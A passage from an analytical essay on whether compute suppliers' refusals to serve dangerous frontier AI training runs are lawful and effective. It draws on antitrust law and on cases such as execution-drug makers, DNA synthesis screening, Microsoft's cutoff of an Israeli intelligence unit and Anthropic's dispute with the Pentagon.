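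When Amodei called for pacing, he warned that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Nine days later, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit that accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI down, at the expense of paying subscribers. These are allegations, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also describes a serious risk that courts would treat such agreements as deals between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. A statute on cooperative research gives only partial protection.

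Several current and former officials think this fear is exaggerated. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet any leading developer with a concrete concern. They may be right about most safety work, such as sharing test results, but it's much less clear that they are right about an agreement not to supply.

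### How suppliers could refuse together lawfully

Congress could exempt safety agreements from competition law. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, calls the request "moat-digging" and suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would protect large companies from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

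A narrower exemption would answer part of the objection. It could cover only runs that an independent evaluator had found dangerous, and lapse after a few months. It could also require suppliers to offer the withheld machines to other customers, so that suppliers couldn't profit from a shortage. But as the hospital example showed, those customers would then free machines elsewhere, which the developer might rent. This condition would protect competition but somewhat weaken the refusal, unless the exemption also let suppliers stop the developer from renting the freed machines.

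Without an exemption, suppliers can still share evidence and decide separately. In 2014 the two federal competition agencies said that companies could usually exchange technical information about cyber threats if they didn't share prices, output or business plans. Mondaq describes this guidance as a useful model, though the guidance doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development. Evidence alone can have a substantial effect. In the earlier calculation, A had a 57% chance of being pivotal once all the suppliers had seen alarming evidence about the run, although none had promised anything.

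Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. A favourable answer makes a government lawsuit less likely but doesn't stop a private customer from suing, as the subscribers did. Companies also lack general guidance. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and aicentral noted in *The “Safety” Cartel* that they had taken public comments until May 2026 but had not replaced the guidelines.

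An independent standard avoids much of the risk under competition law, because the suppliers don't have to agree with one another. A body that none of them controls could publish a test for dangerous runs, and each supplier could decide on its own to write the test into its contracts. If all four did, the effect on the developer would be the same as a joint refusal. The body would have to be truly independent. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association to keep a rival plastic product out of its code, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they could be held liable under competition law. Cloud operators that wrote a standard to exclude a competitor's run would deserve the same treatment.

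Finally, the government could give the order itself. Suppliers may campaign for this together, since American law protects joint lobbying even when competitors would benefit from the result. The Washington lawyers could legally have lobbied as a group for higher fees. Under BIS's November rule, WilmerHale explains, BIS can notify individual companies that they need a licence to export specified items to certain persons or places. If an agency had a similar power over domestic training runs, it could write to A, B, C and D on the same day, and none of them would have to fear a suit for conspiracy. Each supplier's rivals would still have the megawatts to replace it, but they could no longer lawfully do so.

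Requiring every supplier to refuse would take a new statute, and foreign suppliers might still fill the order. But a supplier that says it would refuse if its rivals had to can ask for such a law now, with little sacrifice and without anyone's permission. If it lobbies against one instead, its rivals' willingness to sell is a poor excuse for selling.

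## What happened when suppliers refused

Companies in several industries have turned away customers they thought were doing harm. One customer had a new supplier within hours, while another went without one for more than a decade. None of the publicly known refusals involved a frontier training run, so the cases are only analogies, but they test the claim that a refused customer will always find another supplier.

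### Drugs for executions

American states used to begin most lethal injections with an anaesthetic called sodium thiopental, and by 2010 Hospira was the only American company making it. Hospira planned to move production to Italy, but the Italian authorities wanted a guarantee that none of the drug would be used in executions. Hospira didn't think it could give one, so it left the market in January 2011. Many states switched to pentobarbital, a sedative whose only American supplier was the Danish company Lundbeck. In July 2011, Lundbeck began selling it only to buyers who promised in writing not to pass it on. More than 20 other companies adopted similar limits over the next few years. In May 2016 Pfizer, which had bought Hospira, closed the last open-market source of approved drugs that states could use in executions.

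Nobody else made an approved version of either drug for the American market, so Hospira and Lundbeck would each have had a residual supply index of 0. But a product's only maker can still be replaceable if its customers can use a different product for the same purpose, and the states didn't need a particular drug. Oklahoma had already used pentobarbital in an execution in December 2010, a month before Hospira's announcement.

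Replacing Lundbeck took longer. Texas used its existing stock for about two years, then turned in 2013 to a compounding pharmacy, a business that mixes small batches of medicine to order. When the pharmacy's name became public, its owner asked for the drug back, but Texas kept it. Also in 2013, Florida switched to another sedative, midazolam. Several states passed laws to hide their suppliers' names. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Execution List 2016*, states executed 20 people that year, 17 with pentobarbital and 3 with midazolam.

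| Year | Executions in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 98 |
| 2010 | 46 |
| 2016 | 20 |
| 2025 | 47 |
| 2026, to 5 December | At least 40 |

The fall from 46 to 20 looks like a success for the drug makers, but executions had been falling long before they refused. The yearly totals in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Facts about the Death Penalty* (2016) imply an average fall of 6.6% a year from 1999 to 2010, and 13% a year from then until 2016. If the earlier rate had continued, there would have been about 30 executions in 2016. That leaves only about 10 fewer for the refusals to explain, and they probably don't explain all of those. The Spokesman-Review's *Executions in the United States just fell to a 25-year low* (2016) also pointed to court challenges and waning support. Florida, one of the most active states, spent much of the year unsure whether its death-penalty law was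 valid. (Some court challenges were about the substitute drugs, so the refusals may have contributed to those too.)

The effect is much clearer in individual states. South Carolina executed nobody between May 2011 and September 2024, mainly because it couldn't get the drugs. Its officials made more than 1,300 enquiries, and they found a seller only after a 2023 law let them keep the seller's name secret. Ohio has executed nobody since 2018. Its governor, Mike DeWine, said he feared that drug companies would stop selling medicines to the state for its patients if it used their products in executions.

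Executions rose again although the manufacturers kept refusing. El Cronista's *US reaches 39 executions in 2026* (2026) counted 20 in Florida and 19 in six other states by November. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Florida’s Outlier Status* (2026) reported in August that executions outside Florida were declining. A sufficiently determined government had found ways round the refusals, while others were evidently less determined.

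Some of the substitutes were arguably crueller. Alabama began using nitrogen gas in 2024. In September 2026 a prisoner in Tennessee, Christa Pike, survived two doses of pentobarbital and spent ten days in hospital. Mother Jones' *U.S. Army executes man by firing squad for the first time* (2026) reported that on 5 December the US Army executed Nidal Hasan by firing squad, a method it had last used in 1945. These cases give some support to the worse-actor argument, although the replacement here is a worse method rather than a worse firm. But the drug makers aren't to blame for all of them. Jim Craig, a lawyer who defends prisoners facing execution, told Mother Jones that the Trump administration likes the firing squad because it is brutal, a reason unrelated to any drug shortage.

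The drug makers came close to a joint refusal without signing a pledge. They decided one at a time, under pressure from campaigners and European export rules. Refusing was easier because prisons bought very little. Each company lost almost no revenue and avoided some bad publicity. A cloud operator with a contract worth billions of dollars a year would lose far more revenue by refusing. The drug makers also had to control resale, because prisons could buy from wholesalers. A chip company that sells through distributors would have the same problem, but a cloud operator wouldn't.

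### DNA made to order

Some companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and a customer could misuse it to build a dangerous virus. In 2009, several of the largest companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members check each order for dangerous sequences, verify who the customer is, and decline orders they can't clear. They began doing this voluntarily.

A DNA supplier that declines an order looks easy to replace. Dozens of firms sell DNA, their products are about equally good, and firms that skip checks on orders save money.

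In 2024 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that it had ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, with the FBI's approval. The team disguised its orders in simple ways, and 36 of the companies shipped them. A buyer turned away by the other two could quickly have found another supplier. But the experiment tested how well companies detect dangerous orders, and the replacement excuse is about companies that know what they are selling. The 36 companies didn't knowingly accept orders that the other two had refused, so the experiment doesn't show how often a buyer who has been openly refused succeeds elsewhere.

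*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, an organisation that works to prevent engineered pandemics. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of DNA providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants "strategic ambiguity", so that a criminal can't easily tell which providers would let an order through.

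A short calculation shows why the ambiguity matters. Suppose nine providers in ten would catch a particular order.

- If the buyer knows which providers are careless, the first order succeeds.
- If the buyer has to guess, and a refusal has no consequence except a lost sale, at least one of ten orders succeeds about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).
- If the first provider to catch the order reports the buyer, and the authorities then prevent any more orders, the buyer's chance is only 10%.

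A replaceable firm's refusal can matter a great deal if the firm also tells somebody about it. No-undercut rules among nuclear exporters also depend on exporters reporting their refusals.

The largest change since 2009 has been political. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, traces how screening in the United States went from a voluntary practice to a subject of executive orders and bills in Congress, partly because the industry wanted binding rules. Firms that pay for screening want their competitors to pay for it too. But after 17 years, the companies that refuse have gained a rule for only part of their market. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the latest policy covers only federally funded science, and that Congress would have to act to cover other buyers.

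### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft ordered a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that a unit of Israel's defence ministry was using.

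Microsoft was easy to replace because Amazon and Google already had a large contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of a Dutch data centre within days of the August article, and cited intelligence sources who said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Amazon didn't confirm this. If the report is right, the unit had moved the recordings about six weeks before Microsoft refused.

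The unit lost some AI services and presumably some time, but there is no public evidence that the surveillance stopped. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. It refused so late partly because it had promised not to look at its customers' data, and relied on reporters and its own business records for information. A cloud operator worried about a training run would have the same difficulty, although this case involved storing and analysing data, not training a model.

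### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 Anthropic, the supplier, refused to give the Pentagon the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's involvement. This dispute too was about the use of a finished model, and the danger lay in what the customer might do with it.

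Anthropic was hard to replace when it refused, but that soon changed. Claude had been the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, but Elon Musk's xAI had just agreed to the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI was negotiating. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Changing systems took longer than signing a contract, and Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out.

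People disagree about whether OpenAI supplied what Anthropic had refused to supply. Sam Altman said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Critics doubted that the wording would secure those limits, since it also allowed all lawful purposes, and OpenAI tightened it a few days later. If those limits hold, Anthropic lost the customer, but its competitor's contract included some of what it had asked for. The argument that "someone else will supply it" would then apply to the model but not to the uses that Anthropic objected to.

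The government also punished Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. By June the dispute was easing in parts of the government, according to a Reuters article in The Standard.

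In the invented example, D loses $50 million if it refuses. A firm that refuses a government may lose much more than the contract, and a government that wanted a training run to go ahead could presumably threaten a cloud operator with such losses. If they were large enough, refusing would no longer be feasible.

### Amazon's reported warning

A supplier can also report its concerns and keep supplying. In June 2026 Anthropic released a public version of its most advanced model, called Fable, with safeguards to stop people using it for hacking. An unnamed person quoted in The Standard said Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among several technology leaders who told senior officials that week about security risks in Anthropic's models. Amazon wouldn't confirm this and said only that governments often ask for its advice.

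By the end of the week, the government had ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic switched both off worldwide. Officials believed someone had found a way around the safeguard. Anthropic said the method revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

If Jassy's warning contributed to the order, it achieved in days what Amazon probably couldn't have achieved by withdrawing its machines. Anthropic could have switched to other suppliers, whereas the order applied wherever the models ran. But one anonymous source isn't enough to show that the warning caused the order, and Jassy wasn't the only person to complain. Amazon's motives are also hard to judge, because it owns part of Anthropic and sells competing models.

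A supplier that complains to a government also can't control how the government responds. The order shut out allies as well as adversaries. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology-policy researcher at the University of California, objected that it even barred Anthropic's own Canadian and British employees from doing research. A cloud operator that wanted one safeguard repaired might not have wanted such a broad order.

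### Whether any supplier has refused a run

There seems to be no publicly known case of a cloud operator or chip company refusing a frontier training run because it thought the run was dangerous. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because contracts are confidential and a company with doubts might quote a high price or say it has no spare machines instead of refusing openly. The developer would also have little reason to publicise a refusal. Cen and colleagues' map of the industry records only the deals that companies made, so it wouldn't show refusals.

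In at least one public case, suppliers went ahead despite a customer's own warnings. On 10 June 2026, Amodei repeated that governments should be able to block AI systems that are too dangerous to build. Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) reports that on the same day, a group including Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone announced a plan to raise about $35 billion in debt and provide Anthropic with more than a gigawatt of computing power. Amodei wanted rules for every developer and hadn't called Anthropic's next training run too dangerous, so the deal wasn't necessarily hypocritical.

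The financing could make a later refusal harder. A separate company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, and its lenders rely on the lease payments for repayment. If that company stopped supplying Anthropic during a training run, it would need another tenant quickly or risk defaulting on its debts. The lenders would therefore also have to accept any clause that let it suspend service if the run proved dangerous, probably before the chips arrived.

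### What a six-week delay achieves

No supplier has tested how withholding machines affects a frontier training run, but there is an estimate of what one developer achieved by delaying its own. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data, from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic wanted time to improve security and alignment, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

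In a computer model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Even so, each week that Anthropic delays the run postpones them by less than a day.

The estimate is so small mainly because it assumes that all of Anthropic's other research continues. During the six weeks, researchers keep running experiments and improving algorithms with help from existing AI models. When the run starts, they can use what they have learned, which makes up for much of the lost time. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call this stored-up progress an *overhang*. They also think it plausible that the later stages of training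 alone could turn today's pretrained models into an AI that matches the best human AI researchers. In that case, delaying the next pretraining run might hardly delay the danger.

Restraint that slows the research has a much larger effect in the same model. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. The last two rows of the table come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), in which the milestone is superintelligence.

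| Restraint | What arrives later | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

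A 14-day wait has a larger effect than a six-week delay because it applies to every new model and slows the process by which AI speeds up AI research. Gould and Bostock still consider the effect modest, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of results use the same group's model, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland describes the group's medians for waiting periods as highly uncertain. The group wants a much longer slowdown, so it has some interest in showing that short ones achieve little, although it welcomed Anthropic's decision.

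A supplier's refusal could do more than Anthropic's delay because it takes away machines that the developer also needs for research. If Amazon withdrew and nobody replaced it, Anthropic would lose 11% of the computing power in its five largest deals, by the earlier estimate. If Anthropic's capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for AI chip sales, the loss would set it back about 46 days (ln(1/0.89) / ln 2.5 = 0.127 years). Progress also has other sources, so dangerous capabilities would probably be delayed by less than 46 days, but the delay could still be many times longer than two to three days. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a reason to expect a modest effect. Each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a developer can lose a large share of its machines and fall behind by less than that share suggests.

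A refusal could also have less effect, or none. Another cloud operator might provide the missing machines in a few weeks, or the developer might reassign machines that serve its paying customers, as Anthropic probably could. Even if the refusal caused a delay, the developer might waste it. Anthropic chose its delay and moved staff to safety work, but a developer that lost D's machines might assign its best engineers to find replacements.

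In the earlier calculation, a two-month delay caused by D was worth $167 million, provided that the developer used the time to make the run safer. The AI Futures Project's estimate doesn't directly reduce that figure, because it measures when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how safe they are. But it suggests that a two-month delay would give governments only about three or four more days to prepare, if the developer's research continued as Anthropic's did.

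The effect of a refusal also depends on other developers. Mathur reports Amodei's view that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so one developer's delay may let another go first. But ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers depend heavily on following American ones. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they had nobody to follow. If that is right, slowing the leader would also slow some of the developers behind it, so a refusal could delay more than a single training run.

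### What a handful of refusals can prove

South Carolina went 13 years without an execution after suppliers refused, so it isn't true that someone else always steps in, or always does so soon. A supplier that excuses itself by saying it would be replaced therefore has to give evidence about its own market. The excuse is sometimes correct, since Unit 8200 apparently left Microsoft before Microsoft refused.

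The known cases can't show how often refusals work. People hear about a refusal when a company announces it or a reporter uncovers it, and those refusals may be unusual. Suppose 100 suppliers refuse, and only 10 of them stop their customer. If half of the successes become public but only a tenth of the failures do, the public record will contain 5 successes and 9 failures. A reader would conclude that refusing works 36% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. The public record could also understate the success rate, because a harmful project that quietly collapses for lack of a supplier may never make the news.

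Companies are also more likely to refuse when it costs them little. The drug makers gave up almost no revenue, and Microsoft kept most of its Israeli business. Anthropic is an exception, but it refused to loosen limits it had already set, which may be easier than turning down a new customer. These cases are weak evidence about whether a cloud operator would give up a contract worth $11 billion a year, or what its rivals would do if it did.

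Even where a refusal was followed by less harm, something else may have caused the improvement. Executions, for example, were already falling before 2011. Suppliers of AI training also have limited time to act. Each execution needs new drugs, so a manufacturer that keeps refusing can keep making executions harder, but a developer needs the machines for a training run only until the run ends. After that, a supplier can refuse to host the finished model, but another firm can run a copy on far fewer chips than training required. A refusal that comes six weeks late, as Microsoft's apparently did, might therefore come after the run has ended.

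A count of all refusals, including those never made public, would be better evidence. Cloud operators could give an independent auditor a confidential list of the large training contracts they had turned down, with dates and reasons. The auditor could then check whether each developer found the capacity elsewhere and how long it took, and publish only the totals. With enough cases, D could base its estimate of each rival's chance of refusing on these totals instead of assuming 10%.
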